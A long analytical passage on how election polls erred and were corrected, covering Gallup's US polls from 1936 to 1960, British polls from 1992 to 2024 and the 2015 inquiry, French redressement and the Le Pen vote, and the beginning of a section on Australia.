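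Gallup would have done far better in 1952 by leaving out undecided voters, as he had in the past. Time made the same point after the election and described experienced pollsters struggling to explain why their own figures for Eisenhower could not be trusted. Gallup's correction for 1948 roughly tripled his error compared with leaving the undecided out. His forecast had missed by 9.4 points in the Republican's favour in 1948, and it missed by 8.7 points in the Democrat's favour in 1952.

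Stouffer saw a trend towards Stevenson in the polls and thought the odds were about even. After the result, he praised the pollsters in The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Lay Ike's Win to Personality; Stouffer Commends Pollsters' Predictions* (1952) for admitting that they could not tell how undecided voters would behave. He allowed that a strong Republican finish might have moved these voters, but he also said that they seemed to have split exactly as decided voters did. If so, no late swing is needed to explain the miss. The pollsters were reasonably cautious in reporting that 13% were undecided. Their mistake was assuming, from one election, that undecided voters would break as they had in 1948.

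### 1956 and 1960

The New York Times lost confidence in the polls after 1948 and 1952 and tried replacing them in 1956. According to Nieman Lab, the paper sent two dozen reporters to 27 states to interview everyone from political scientists to bartenders. The reporters concluded that Eisenhower would beat Stevenson again, but probably by less than his 10.5-point margin in 1952. He won by 15 points. Gallup and Roper both had him ahead by 19, about 4 points too high, while the reporters expected his margin to shrink when it grew.

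In 1960 Gallup had John F. Kennedy ahead of Richard Nixon by 2 points, and Kennedy won by 0.2 points. Roper's final poll had Nixon narrowly ahead, according to the Kiowa County Press's *Epic miscalls and landslides unforeseen*.

By 1960 Gallup had changed how he handled undecided voters. Time's *Battle of the Pollsters* (1960) reported that he counted people who were only leaning towards a candidate as decided, which left 6% undecided in a summer poll. A rival, Sam Lubell, found 18% undecided in his own canvass, and the columnist Joseph Alsop criticised Gallup for not announcing the practice. It improved on the 1952 method by using what voters said in the current campaign instead of what others had done in an earlier one. Gallup also excluded people who had not registered or had not voted at the last national election, an early likely-voter model.

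### How quickly random selection replaced quotas

Pollsters moved to probability sampling slowly. Roper tried it in some surveys in 1949 without success. Woodward's *Public Opinion Research 1951-1970* (1951), a mock history written as if from 1970, described the profession as just emerging from an argument over whether probability samples would replace every other kind or remain an ideal. EBSCO's *Gallup polls* dates Gallup's replacement of quotas with random selection to the 1950s, so the change came years after he announced it.

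Cost was one obstacle to replacing quota samples. An interviewer filling a quota can go next door when nobody is home, but probability sampling requires a return visit because people who are hard to find may vote differently. The research council's committee noted that pollsters had kept quotas in 1948 partly because they were cheaper. Igo (2006), a historian of polling, argues that commercial sponsors and pressures also worked against better sampling at Gallup's and Roper's firms.

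### Errors before and after the changes

The American Presidency Project's figures for Gallup show what happened to the size and direction of the error:

| Election | Final estimate (Republican–Democrat) | Result | Error on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 44.3–55.7 | 36.5–60.8 | 12.9 too Republican |
| 1940 | 48–52 | 44.8–54.7 | 5.9 too Republican |
| 1944 | 48.5–51.5 | 45.9–53.4 | 4.5 too Republican |
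| 1948 | 49.5–44.5 | 45.1–49.5 | 9.4 too Republican |
| 1952 | 51–49 | 55.1–44.4 | 8.7 too Democratic |
| 1956 | 59.5–40.5 | 57.4–42.0 | 3.6 too Republican |
| 1960 | 49–51 | 49.5–49.7 | 1.8 too Democratic |

Gallup overstated the Republican in all four elections up to 1948, by an average of 8.2 points. Four errors in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so they are at most suggestive of a consistent bias, but quota samples that missed poorer Democrats would produce this pattern. From 1956 to 2012 his firm's average absolute error on the margin was 3.3 points, and the error never again reached 7. An improvement that lasted fifteen elections is unlikely to be luck, though some of those elections may have been easier to poll.

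Larger samples do not explain the improvement. Gallup's sample was 50,000 in 1936. McGill University's *The performance of the Gallup poll in 10 U.S. Presidential Elections* lists a sample of 8,144 for 1956, and by 1972 the sample was down to 3,689.

Late interviewing probably helped, since it would have caught much of the swing to Truman. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Gallup polled into early November in 1936 and 1940 and still overstated the Republicans by 12.9 and 5.9 points. The Republican lean most likely disappeared because samples improved. Random selection may not account for all of that improvement, because the lean was already absent among Gallup's decided voters in 1952, when the profession was still arguing about quotas and pollsters had only recently begun interviewing in the evening and trying harder to reach the poor.

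Pollsters in other countries kept quotas for much longer. CBS News reports that many British firms still used them in 1992, when the polls wrongly pointed to a Labour victory.

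## Britain from 1992 to 2024: three misses and their corrections

British pollsters were still using quota samples in 2015, decades after Gallup's firm had given them up in the United States. In seven of the nine general elections from 1992 to 2024, their final polls overstated Labour relative to the Conservatives. The exceptions were 2010, when the error was tiny, and 2017, the first election after pollsters reworked their methods to stop overstating Labour.

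The table compares the average final poll with the result in Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland and its separate parties. The figures up to 2015 come from *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016). Later averages come from the British Polling Council (2017), the industry body to which most firms belong, and from its reviews of the next two elections.

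| Election | Conservatives: polls / result | Labour: polls / result | Error on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 37.6 / 42.8 | 39.1 / 35.2 | 9.1 towards Labour |
| 1997 | 30.2 / 31.5 | 47.7 / 44.3 | 4.7 towards Labour |
| 2001 | 30.9 / 32.7 | 45.1 / 42.0 | 4.9 towards Labour |
| 2005 | 31.8 / 33.2 | 38.0 / 36.1 | 3.3 towards Labour |
| 2010 | 35.4 / 36.9 | 27.5 / 29.7 | 0.7 towards Conservatives |
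| 2015 | 33.7 / 37.8 | 33.6 / 31.2 | 6.5 towards Labour |
| 2017 | 43.7 / 43.5 | 35.8 / 41.0 | 5.4 towards Conservatives |
| 2019 | 43.3 / 44.7 | 33.5 / 33.0 | 1.9 towards Labour |
| 2024 | 21.6 / 24.4 | 38.7 / 34.7 | 6.8 towards Labour |

The 2015 row covers the final polls of the council's nine members. Jennings and Wlezien's figure for the Conservatives that year, 33.2%, is lower because they averaged polls from the whole last week of the campaign.

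### 1992 and the four elections after it

The final polls of 1992 ranged from a 3-point Labour lead to a 1-point Conservative lead, but the Conservatives won by 7.6 points. The polls' error on the margin was the largest at any British general election since polling began there in 1945.

The Market Research Society, the researchers' professional body, published its inquiry in 1994. According to Sturgis and colleagues, the inquiry attributed much of the error to late swing, which it defined broadly enough to include people who said they would vote and then did not. It also blamed the quotas, because most firms had taken their targets from a 1990 readership survey and some of those targets did not match the 1991 census.

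Several firms then began weighting by past vote. Some also began reallocating people who would not state a preference, because they thought many of them were Conservatives. Suppose 405 respondents choose the Conservatives, 495 choose Labour and 100 won't say. Of those 100, 70 voted Conservative last time and 30 voted Labour. In 2015, ICM counted each such respondent as half a vote for their previous party. That adds 35 votes to the Conservatives and 15 to Labour, which raises the Conservative share from 45% to 46.3%.

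The polls understated the Conservatives by 5.2 points in 1992, but by only 1.3 to 1.8 points at each of the next four elections. Their overstatement of Labour shrank more slowly, from 3.9 points in 1992 to 3.4 in 1997, 3.1 in 2001 and 1.9 in 2005. The 2005 polls were more accurate without three that finished early, one of which had Labour 14 points ahead. The remaining six overstated Labour's lead by 2.1 points.

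Some improvement was likely after such a large miss even if nobody had changed anything, but the 1997 polls allow a comparison between firms within one election. By then ICM and Gallup had moved from face-to-face interviews to the telephone, while Harris, MORI and NOP had not. The two telephone firms had Labour ahead by 12 points on average, close to the actual lead of 12.8. The other three firms' four final polls had Labour ahead by about 20 on average. Telephone interviewing may not explain the whole difference, since ICM also used past-vote weighting and reallocation.

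In 2010 the polls understated Labour for the first time since 1983. A centre-left rival to Labour surged in both elections, and in 2010 the final polls put the Liberal Democrats at 27.7%, but they won 23.6%. The polls that year understated Labour and the Conservatives by similar amounts, so the small error on the margin between them was partly luck.

### How the 2015 inquiry tested the explanations

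In 2015 no member of the British Polling Council had the Conservatives more than a point ahead. They won by 6.6 points and took a majority of seats, when almost everyone had expected a hung parliament, in which no party has a majority. The next day the council and the Market Research Society announced an inquiry, led by Patrick Sturgis of the University of Southampton. All nine firms handed over their raw data. Sturgis and colleagues reproduced every published estimate, which ruled out calculation errors.

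They first looked for late swing, which had been the main explanation for the 1970 miss and a prominent one in 1992. Five firms had re-interviewed their respondents after the vote and collected usable data. If people had changed their minds at the last minute, the same respondents should have shown a larger Conservative lead the second time. The lead grew by 1.8 points on average, or by 0.6 when larger surveys counted for more. Among respondents from the final polls alone, it shrank by 0.4. Late swing could explain at most about 1 point of the error.

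Survation, one of the nine, disagreed. It had an unpublished telephone poll from the eve of the election that put the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%, almost exactly the result. Sturgis and colleagues thought the match was more likely due to chance, or to the unusual group of people who could be reached in a single six-hour session.

The repeat interviews are also evidence against the "shy Tory" theory, that Conservatives hid their support before the election but admitted it afterwards. People could have lied both times, but in two large surveys taken soon after the election, many were willing to say they had voted Conservative.

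The inquiry next tested whether errors in predicting turnout explained the miss. For firms that had gone back to their respondents, it recalculated the estimates using only people who later reported voting. The results ranged from a Labour lead of 2.1 points to a Conservative lead of 0.5. The final polls of all nine firms, before rounding, had ranged from a Labour lead of 2.7 to a Conservative lead of 0.7, so even knowing exactly which respondents would vote would not have corrected the error.

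There were signs of herding. The variation between polls fell by half from early in the campaign to the day before the vote, although with so few polls the trend was not statistically significant. Five firms changed their adjustments during the campaign, but the inquiry found that their final estimates would have been slightly further from the result without the changes. Applying one set of weights to every firm's data spread the polls out, from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative lead. Even the most Conservative of these estimates was more than 4 points short of the actual Conservative lead, so herding may explain why the polls agreed but not why they were all wrong.

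The remaining explanation was that the samples were unrepresentative. The two post-election surveys, the British Election Study and British Social Attitudes, drew addresses at random and sent interviewers back repeatedly. They found Conservative leads of 7 and 6 points. When Sturgis and colleagues took only the people whom the British Social Attitudes interviewers had reached on the first visit, and weighted them as a pollster would, Labour led by 8 points. People who are easy to reach evidently vote differently from people of the same age and sex who are harder to reach.

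The inquiry could not identify exactly which people the polls had missed. The polls included too few people over 75, but the Conservative lead was about the same among them as among those aged 65 to 74, so correcting the shortfall would have changed little. Almost all the polls also included too many people who said they had voted in 2010, especially among the young.

### The missing non-voters

Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser based their explanation on that last fact in *Missing Non-Voters and Misweighted Samples*. According to the summary in *A Moving Target?*, pollsters sampled too few politically disengaged people and gave too much weight to those who stood in for them, which inflated Labour's share in the 2015 polls.

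Suppose, for example, that 30% of adults are young, and that 45% of the young and 75% of everyone else vote. Young people then make up about 20% of voters. If Labour wins 60% of the young and 40% of the rest in a two-party race, its share is 44.1%. If a poll reaches only people who vote, but the pollster weights the sample to match the adult population, the young count for 30% of it and Labour's share comes out at 46%. The poll understates Labour's deficit by 3.8 points.

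Asking these respondents whether they will vote does not help, because they all will. This fits the inquiry's finding that knowing who had voted made no difference to the estimates.

A pollster could correct the poll in the example by finding the missing non-voters, or by weighting young respondents by 45% and older ones by 75%, even though all of them will vote. Both corrections give Labour 44.1%. The second is much cheaper, but it works only while polls keep missing non-voters to the same extent and turnout by age stays the same.

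### Correcting the cause or the direction

The pollsters had planned to explain their new methods in 2019, but a snap election came in June 2017. The British Polling Council published each firm's changes during the campaign. Some were meant to make samples more representative, which pollsters could check against outside sources without using the election result. YouGov recruited more people with little interest in politics and used the British Election Study to set its targets for political attention. Kantar made sure that enough of its weighted sample was over 70 and that graduates were not overrepresented.

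Other changes shifted the estimates toward the Conservatives, whom the polls had underestimated in 2015. ICM assumed that people who would reveal neither their current preference nor their past vote were 20% more likely to be Conservative and 20% less likely to be Labour. ComRes introduced a likely-voter model based on turnout in different neighbourhoods, with age and social class as the main factors. When it reran its final 2015 poll with the model, it got a 5-point Conservative lead and concluded that the critical problem was turnout rather than sampling. Sturgis and colleagues had found that it was sampling rather than turnout.

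A corrected polling method's success on the last election is weak evidence that it works, because the pollster already knows the result. In *Differential turnout between polls and the election*, Opinium reworked its final 2015 poll in stages. The raw data put the Conservatives ahead of Labour by 34% to 33%. Weighting by finer age groups made it a tie, correcting for turnout gave the Conservatives a 2-point lead, and weighting by party leanings widened that to 37% against 32%. Opinium would have had far less reason to adopt these changes if they had moved the figures towards Labour.

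Past-vote weighting is harder to classify, because it corrects a measurable imbalance in the sample without establishing what caused it.

### 2017: the same polls with and without the turnout correction

The Conservatives began the 2017 campaign with a huge lead, which narrowed in every firm's polls. A week before the vote, Wells, who ran YouGov's political polling, attributed the remaining differences between firms almost entirely to how they treated turnout (*The pollsters' experimental election*, 2017).

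Two days before the 2017 election, Sturgis and Jennings (2017) compared each firm's estimate in eleven recent polls before and after it applied turnout weights, which adjust for each respondent's estimated chance of voting. Both versions included the usual weights for demographics and past vote. The average Conservative lead was 5 points before turnout weights and 10 after. In 2015, turnout weights had added less than 1 point.

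The table shows nine of those polls, using each firm's final poll where the council lists one. A minus sign means Labour was ahead. The Conservatives won by 2.5 points.

| Firm | How it estimated turnout | Fieldwork ended | Lead before turnout weights | Lead after | Lead in final poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 2015 turnout by age and class | 29 May | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Ipsos MORI | Near-certain to vote, and usually votes | 1 June | −3 | 5 | 8 |
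| Panelbase | Stated likelihood | 1 June | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| ComRes | Model using age and class | 26 May | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Kantar | Model using stated likelihood, age and past voting | 30 May | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Opinium | Certain to vote | 24 May | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| ORB | Stated likelihood | 4 June | 6 | 9 | – |
| YouGov | Stated likelihood, halved for 2015 non-voters | 31 May | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Survation (telephone) | Same method as in 2015 | 27 May | 6 | 6 | 1 |

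Opinion was moving during the campaign, so the polls closest to election day give the fairest test. Six of them finished on or after 29 May. Their average Conservative lead was 2.5 points before turnout weighting, which matched the result exactly, and 7.8 points after it. Weighting also raised the average absolute error on the margin from 2.5 points to 5.3. It made four of the six polls less accurate, left YouGov's accuracy unchanged, and improved only Ipsos MORI's poll, which had shown Labour ahead before weighting.

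Models based on demographics had the largest effect, raising the Conservative lead by 5.4 points on average, compared with 3.7 for firms that relied on what respondents said about themselves. But the table shows that a strict rule based on respondents' own answers could hurt accuracy nearly as much, as it did for Panelbase.

The final polls showed the same gap. The seven firms in the table that had changed their methods and published a final poll with the council had the Conservatives ahead by an average of 8.1 points. Survation, which had kept its old method, had them ahead by 1. Its 1.5-point error on the lead was well within sampling error, so the poll may have been lucky as well as sound. It also understated the Conservatives' share by 2.5 points. Elections Etc's *How did the election forecasts do in 2017?* (2019) lists two companies outside the council. SurveyMonkey had the Conservatives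 ahead by 4 points and Qriously had Labour ahead by 2.

The Conversation's *Why 2017 UK election polls underestimated Labour* examined the raw answers in the final polls, before any weighting. On average, these put the Conservatives just 1 point ahead, and most of the 2017 error came from the adjustments. In 2015, by contrast, the raw and published figures had pointed to the same outcome, so that year's error was already in the samples.

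A turnout correction that would have worked in 2015 failed in 2017 because turnout weights had become more powerful. Before the vote, Sturgis and Jennings gave two reasons for this change. Age now divided the parties more sharply, so reducing the weight of young respondents lowered Labour's estimated share more. Firms were also using more aggressive weights to make up for having too many likely voters in their samples, which amounted to "getting the turnout probabilities wrong" on purpose.

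A third reason is that some firms had probably corrected the same error twice. Suppose the pollster in the earlier example finds the missing non-voters and correctly removes them, leaving a sample that is 20% young. If the pollster then weights the young by 45% and the rest by 75%, Labour's share falls to 42.7%, and the poll understates Labour's margin by 2.8 points. Several firms had improved their samples by 2017 and still applied the new turnout rules. The polls were accurate before turnout weighting, which suggests that the better samples were enough.

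YouGov also published a forecast that did much better. It used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which uses a very large sample to estimate how each type of person will vote, then applies those estimates to the population of each constituency. Jennings, in *The Polls in 2017*, credits the forecast with predicting the hung parliament. Using MRP did not guarantee accuracy. Elections Etc notes that Lord Ashcroft, another pollster, also used it and overestimated the Conservatives.

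*Twilight of the polls* (Prosser and Mellon, 2018) reviewed past misses and found that the most common causes were unrepresentative samples, weighting, and undecided voters breaking in one direction, while late swing and turnout models played a smaller part. In 2017, however, pollsters introduced a new error when they tried to correct an earlier one.

The British Polling Council decided against another formal inquiry because the Sturgis report was available and some polls had been close. It asked each firm to report on what it had learned. A House of Lords committee on political polling did investigate and published *The Politics of Polling* in April 2018. The committee rejected a ban on publishing polls before elections and asked the council to take a larger role in overseeing how pollsters work and how the media report their results.

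### 2019 and 2024

According to the British Polling Council, the polls were more accurate in 2019 than at any election since 2005. On average, they understated the Conservatives by 1.4 points and overstated Labour by 0.5. Firms differed widely, as their errors on the Conservative-Labour margin show (L means the poll was too favourable to Labour, and C to the Conservatives).

| Firm | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
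|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 7.6 L | 9.5 C | 5.7 L | – |
| ComRes (Savanta in 2024) | 5.6 L | 7.5 C | 6.7 L | 8.7 L |
| Ipsos | 5.6 L | 5.5 C | 0.7 L | 7.7 L |
| YouGov | 6.6 L | 4.5 C | 2.7 L | 6.7 L |
| Opinium | 5.6 L | 4.5 C | 0.3 C | 9.7 L |
| Kantar (Verian in 2024) | 5.6 L | 2.5 C | 0.3 C | 4.7 L |
| Survation | 6.6 L | 1.5 L | 0.7 L | 7.7 L |

ICM and ComRes had the two largest errors in this group in 2017 and again in 2019, when they erred in the opposite direction. Survation did best over those two elections, but in 2024 it overstated Labour's lead by about as much as Ipsos did, so its earlier success is weak evidence that pollsters should leave their methods alone.

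Labour won the 2024 election by 10 points, but the final polls had it 17 ahead on average. All eighteen firms in the British Polling Council's *The Performance of the Polls in the 2024 General Election* overstated Labour and understated the Conservatives. Sampling error can't explain a miss shared so widely, and the miss was slightly larger than the one that led to the 2015 inquiry. The council said the polls had correctly shown that Labour was heading for a very large win and that Reform UK, a right-wing party, was gaining serious support. It also acknowledged that polls have long tended to overstate Labour.

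A commentator in The Independent called that statement complacent and argued for an inquiry like the one after 2015. The commentator noted that the reaction was muted because the polls had got the winner right. Sturgis and colleagues had anticipated this eight years earlier: "Inquiries are not launched when the polls over-estimate a landslide."

The firms published their own reviews instead, and these disagreed. *Where did the polls go wrong?* lists their explanations as late swing, religion, turnout, "shy Tories" and age. In May 2025 the pollsters met to compare findings. The British Polling Council's summary, *Polling Lessons from 2024*, described the overstatement of Labour as the largest since 1979 and its causes as still unclear. One possible cause was that supporters of some parties had become more willing to answer polls than supporters of others. The pollsters were waiting to test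 this with the British Election Study's random-sample survey, the kind of evidence that had settled the argument about 2015. Fieldhouse, Green and colleagues (2025) have since released it as *2024 British Election Study Post-Election Random Probability Survey*.

YouGov announced before both the meeting and the survey that it would adopt a new method from January 2025. A firm that changes its method before anyone has established the cause of the 2024 miss can still check the new method against the 2024 result. ComRes and Opinium made the same kind of check on their 2015 polls, however, and then overstated the Conservative lead in 2017.

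## France after 2002: correcting for the far-right vote

French pollsters were already adjusting for hidden far-right voters in 2002, when they had their best-known failure. They underestimated support for Jean-Marie Le Pen, leader of the far-right National Front, by 3 to 6 points. At the next presidential election, in 2007, they overestimated it by about 3 to 6 points.

France elects its president in two rounds, and only the top two candidates go on to the second. Before the first round on April 21, 2002, the polls pointed to a runoff between the president, Jacques Chirac, and the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin. Chirac won 19.9%, but the far-right candidate, Jean-Marie Le Pen, came second with 16.9%, ahead of Jospin on 16.2%. Le Monde (2002) reported the result and Jospin's retirement from politics. Chirac won the runoff with 82%.

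Claire Durand, a polling specialist at the Université de Montréal, examined the 2002 polling failure with two colleagues. Université Laval's *Le Pen, une erreur méthodologique?* reports that the final polls from six firms were close to the results for Chirac and Jospin, and that five of the six had Jospin at 18%. All six understated Le Pen. They had Jospin roughly 4 to 7 points ahead of him, but Jospin finished 0.7 points behind. Durand thought getting the order wrong did more damage than the size of the error.

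The polls may also have helped cause the upset. Cayrol (2002), who ran the polling firm CSA, argued in *The 2002 French Elections* that voters had misjudged the effect of their first-round votes. A left-wing voter who thought Jospin was certain to reach the runoff could support a smaller left-wing party without worrying about eliminating him. Nobody knows how many people reasoned this way.

### From the interviews to the published score

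French pollsters begin with a quota sample, matched to the population on sex, age, occupation and region. They then correct it, mainly by weighting respondents by the votes they recall casting, a process called redressement. *Should Recall of Previous Votes Be Used to Adjust Estimates* (Durand, Deslauriers and Valois, 2015) traces the practice to the first European polls after the Second World War, which understated the Communist vote. Pollsters now justify it by saying that too few people in their samples admit to voting for the far right.

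Durand and colleagues compared the votes poll respondents recalled casting with the results of twelve French, Canadian and Quebec elections. Recalled support for far-right and populist parties was about 5.5 points too low, after allowing for other influences. Only three of the elections were French, and they grouped Le Pen with much milder Canadian parties.

A French pollster usually runs the correction several times, with different past elections or other criteria as the reference. Each run gives a column of estimates, and the pollster chooses the score to publish. In 2002 the regulator, the Commission des sondages, checked whether published scores fell between the lowest and highest estimates. It found that firms were publishing more and more scores outside their own range, and called this the most worrying practice of the campaign.

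In one poll on a possible runoff, every version of the correction put Jospin between 54.3% and 56.7%, but the firm published 51%. Its representatives told the commission that they had smoothed the figure, taking account of their previous poll and other firms' results, to avoid creating a media event from doubtful data. The commission replied that the firm should have withheld the poll, because the published number was closer to political commentary. In another case, the commission accepted a score above the range for a small far-right party in the legislative elections, after the firm argued that many of the party's candidates were local notables.

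When weighting rules are fixed and published, the same interviews always produce the same estimate, so an outsider with the data can recalculate it, as the British inquiry did for every firm in 2015. Two French pollsters using redressement, their own corrections to the raw results, could publish different scores from identical interviews, and in 2002 outsiders could not check either score. A new law had given the public the right to consult pollsters' technical notices, but the commission kept confidential the fuller files, which contained the data it used to check the corrections.

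Judgement also made it easy for firms to herd. Suppose each of the six had drawn an independent random sample in which 600 people named a candidate, and Jospin's true support was 18%. About one poll in four would round to 18%, and at least five of the six would do so about once in 200 elections. The firms used quota samples, so this calculation is only approximate, but Durand also ruled out coincidence. Most of the pollsters had studied at the same Paris institution and probably talked before publishing. Durand nicknamed this habit the "Saint-Guillaume effect" after the institution's street.

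The correction known as redressement was supposed to raise Le Pen's score, but herding probably held it down. Durand noted that the polls had detected his rise in the last weeks, and doubted that any firm would have risked its credibility by publishing a poll with him in second place. Durand also blamed sampling that missed people with unlisted telephone numbers and elderly people in care homes, who tend to vote further to the right. Fieldwork lasted 2.2 days on average, compared with six or seven days in Canada, so the samples favoured people who were easy to reach. Durand found that respondents seldom lied or changed their minds at the last minute.

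Durand proposed that pollsters publish the figures they had before applying their professional judgement. The commission wanted newspapers to print the full range, with each firm's chosen score in a separate column. Most pollsters told the commission that the press would refuse because a single number is easier to read.

### The right order in 2007

In 2007 the polls correctly put Nicolas Sarkozy first, Ségolène Royal second, François Bayrou third and Le Pen fourth. Randall (2007), in *Could there be one delicious last twist?*, wrote that earlier worries about undeclared Le Pen supporters had proved unfounded.

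*Assessing the Accuracy of Polls for the French Presidential Election*, a Sciences Po study, found that on some measures the 2007 polls were no more accurate than those in 2002, and that pollsters had left their techniques largely unchanged. The polls got the order right mainly because the candidates were far apart. Sarkozy won 31.2%, Royal 25.9%, Bayrou 18.6% and Le Pen 10.4%, so at least 5 points separated each from the next. In 2002, only 3.7 points had separated first place from third.

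The last polls before the 2007 vote had Le Pen at roughly 13% to 16%, overstating his support by about 3 to 6 points. The error was as large as the one in 2002, but it caused no scandal because he was never close to the runoff.

Weighting by past vote could have produced this kind of error even if nobody had deliberately raised Le Pen's score, because some people misreport how they voted. Suppose 17% of voters chose Le Pen last time and 60% of them remain loyal, so his true support is now 10.2%. Half of the defectors say they voted for someone else. In a perfect sample, 13.6% then recall voting for him, and three quarters of them still support him. A pollster who weights this group up to 17% of the sample would estimate his support at 12.75%, about 2.5 points too high. Late switching to Sarkozy, who was competing for the same voters, could also explain some of the real error.

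Durand and colleagues tested the correction on 22 estimates of party support from Canada, Quebec and France. On average, it made no significant difference to accuracy. It tended to make estimates less accurate for far-right and populist parties, which are the main reason for using it, and more accurate for parties that were gaining support. The evidence for both patterns was weak, because the model that combined them was not statistically significant.

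Changing how interviewers ask about past votes appeared more promising. In face-to-face interviews for the 2007 French academic election study, respondents recorded their past vote using a ballot box. This substantially reduced the shortfall in recalled votes for Le Pen, which suggests that many of his missing voters were in the sample but reluctant to say they had voted for him.

Quebec's pollsters tried another remedy, a set formula for assigning voters who would not state a preference. They traditionally gave 60% of these voters to the Liberals, 30% to the Parti Québécois and 10% to a smaller right-wing party, the ADQ. In 2002 the main firms began dividing them in proportion to each party's declared support, and the ADQ's support seemed to surge. If 15% of respondents won't say, and the rest split 36% for the ADQ and 32% each for the Liberals and the Parti Québécois, the old formula puts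 the Liberals ahead of the ADQ by 36.2% to 32.1%, while the new one puts the ADQ ahead by 36% to 32%. Durand concluded that the change had been enough to put the ADQ ahead of the Liberals in some polls.

### Narrower limits on judgement

The Commission des sondages found in 2007 that firms were still publishing scores outside their range. It began requiring them to justify each case and, when they drew on other opinion questions, to use those questions the same way throughout a campaign. In March 2007 it publicly expressed the strongest reservations about two polls because of how the firm had corrected them. *Rapport d'information* (Portelli and Sueur, 2010), a report for the French Senate, proposed letting the public see the exact methods of correction (redressement).

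By 2017 the Commission des sondages expected each polling firm to choose one column of corrected estimates and use it for every candidate. A firm could move the figures towards another column if it did so in the same proportion for all candidates, but it could make an exception for a single candidate only rarely and with serious justification. The regulator also began putting pollsters' notices online. It issued no formal public corrections during the 2017 presidential campaign, compared with seven in 2012.

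French pollsters therefore kept redressement but lost much of their freedom to adjust individual scores. Harris Interactive's notice *Baromètre d'intentions de vote pour l'élection présidentielle de 2022* (2022) describes quota sampling followed by weighting on demographics and past voting. Toluna Harris Interactive's *Intentions de vote à la présidentielle de 2027* (2026) describes the same procedure.

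### Five elections with a Le Pen on the ballot

Marine Le Pen succeeded her father, Jean-Marie, as the party's candidate in 2012. The poll figures in the table are approximate ranges for the final polls of each campaign.

| First round | Final polls for Le Pen | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 11–14% | 16.9% | 3 to 6 points too low |
| 2007 | 13–16% | 10.4% | 3 to 6 too high |
| 2012 | 14–17% | 17.9% | 1 to 4 too low |
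| 2017 | 21–23% | 21.3% | from about right to 2 too high |
| 2022 | 22–25% | 23.2% | from 1 too low to 2 too high |

The polling error on the far-right vote reversed direction in 2007 and again in 2012, and then nearly disappeared. Ifop (2012) already had Marine Le Pen at 16.5% two weeks before the vote, so the 2012 polls had not simply swung at the last moment.

In both 2007 and 2012, the polls put the National Front between its previous result and its new one. Recalled-vote weighting would have this effect if people adjust their memories to fit their current choice, because it pulls each estimate towards the last election. The Norwegian researchers Waldahl and Aardal warned in 1982 that it would understate both the gains of rising parties and the losses of declining ones. The National Front's vote fell by 6.4 points between 2002 and 2007, then rose by 7.5 by 2012. From 2017 to 2022 it rose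 by only 1.9, so the method had less error to introduce. The reversals may therefore be due more to how far the vote moved than to pollsters overreacting to their last mistake. This explanation does not fit 2017, when support rose by 3.4 points but most polls were slightly too high.

The shrinking error is some evidence that pollsters learned, especially since polling errors usually grow with a party's size. Ranking the candidates was also harder in 2017 than in 2007, because only 4.4 points separated the top four, but on average the polls had them in the right order.

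The regulator's limits on judgement may have helped, but so may the move to online interviews. According to a session of the French statistical society (SFdS, 2017), online polling had become almost universal and should in principle reduce the embarrassment of admitting an unpopular choice. Voting for Marine Le Pen was probably also less embarrassing than voting for her father. Five elections are too few to separate these possible causes.

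*Rapport de force électoral 2022* (Commission des sondages, 2022), the notice for one poll, lets readers compare results from the same interviews before and after correction. The poll came out on April 5, 2022, five days before the first round.

| Candidate | Raw | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron | 24.9% | 25% | 27.8% |
| Marine Le Pen | 24.0% | 23% | 23.2% |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 16.6% | 16% | 22.0% |
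| Éric Zemmour | 9.0% | 11% | 7.1% |
| Valérie Pécresse | 6.0% | 8% | 4.8% |

The correction made Le Pen's figure almost exact. It also added 2 points each to Zemmour, a rival far-right candidate, and Pécresse, of the mainstream right, whose raw figures were already too high. Across all twelve candidates, the average absolute error rose from 1.4 points to 1.5. Some voters probably changed their minds in the last five days, so the raw figures may have been slightly more accurate partly by luck.

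The most serious polling error of 2022 was on the left. Published polls had Le Pen 7 points ahead of Mélenchon for the second runoff place, but she beat him by only 1.2 points. That error of about 6 points was as large as the one that led polls to miss Jospin's elimination in 2002.

### Regional and legislative elections

In other elections, polls have recently overstated the far right. The Revue Politique et Parlementaire reports that lists of the National Rally, formerly the National Front, finished far below their poll scores in the 2021 regional elections. About two thirds of voters stayed at home, and past-vote weighting does not correct for turnout.

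The National Rally and its allies led the first round of the 2024 legislative elections. The last projections before the second round gave them roughly 170 to 230 of the 577 seats, but they won 143. This error differed from the earlier ones because pollsters already had the first-round results and had to estimate what supporters of eliminated or withdrawn candidates would do.

Third-placed candidates withdrew in more than 200 constituencies, mostly to unite the vote against the National Rally. Ipsos told the Assemblée nationale in 2025 that the line-ups had changed enormously up to the Tuesday evening deadline. It had interviewed a very large sample to measure preferences for each type of contest, such as National Rally against the left-wing alliance, and applied the results to constituencies. Elabe, another firm, also faced questions there about its assumed vote transfers. Its figures implied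 that only 86% of the left-wing alliance's first-round voters would back the same candidate in the second round.

Small errors in these transfers can change many seats. Suppose the National Rally gets 40% in the first round in a constituency, the left 32% and a centrist 28%, and the centrist withdraws. If 45% of the centrist's voters move to the left and 25% to the National Rally, the National Rally wins with 51.3%. If 55% move to the left and 18% to the National Rally, it loses with 48.7%. A pollster who gets transfers wrong by this much will misjudge every seat with a similar balance in the same direction. The commission had limited pollsters' discretion over voting intentions, but according to Ipsos it had announced that it would not check seat projections.

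## Australia after 2019: new weighting and disclosure rules

Voting is compulsory in Australia, so pollsters there don't need the likely-voter models that went wrong in Britain in 2017. When their polls miss, the cause is more probably the samples or the weights. The final polls overstated support for the centre-left Labor Party by 2.9 points in 2019. Pollsters then changed their methods, and in 2025 the final polls understated Labor's support by 2.9 points.

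Compulsory voting also makes polling harder. Election analyst Bonham (2019) points out in *The Miracle Is Over* that people with no interest in politics have to vote, but pollsters can hardly reach them by any method. If they vote differently from the people who answer polls, the estimate will be wrong.

### The two-party-preferred vote

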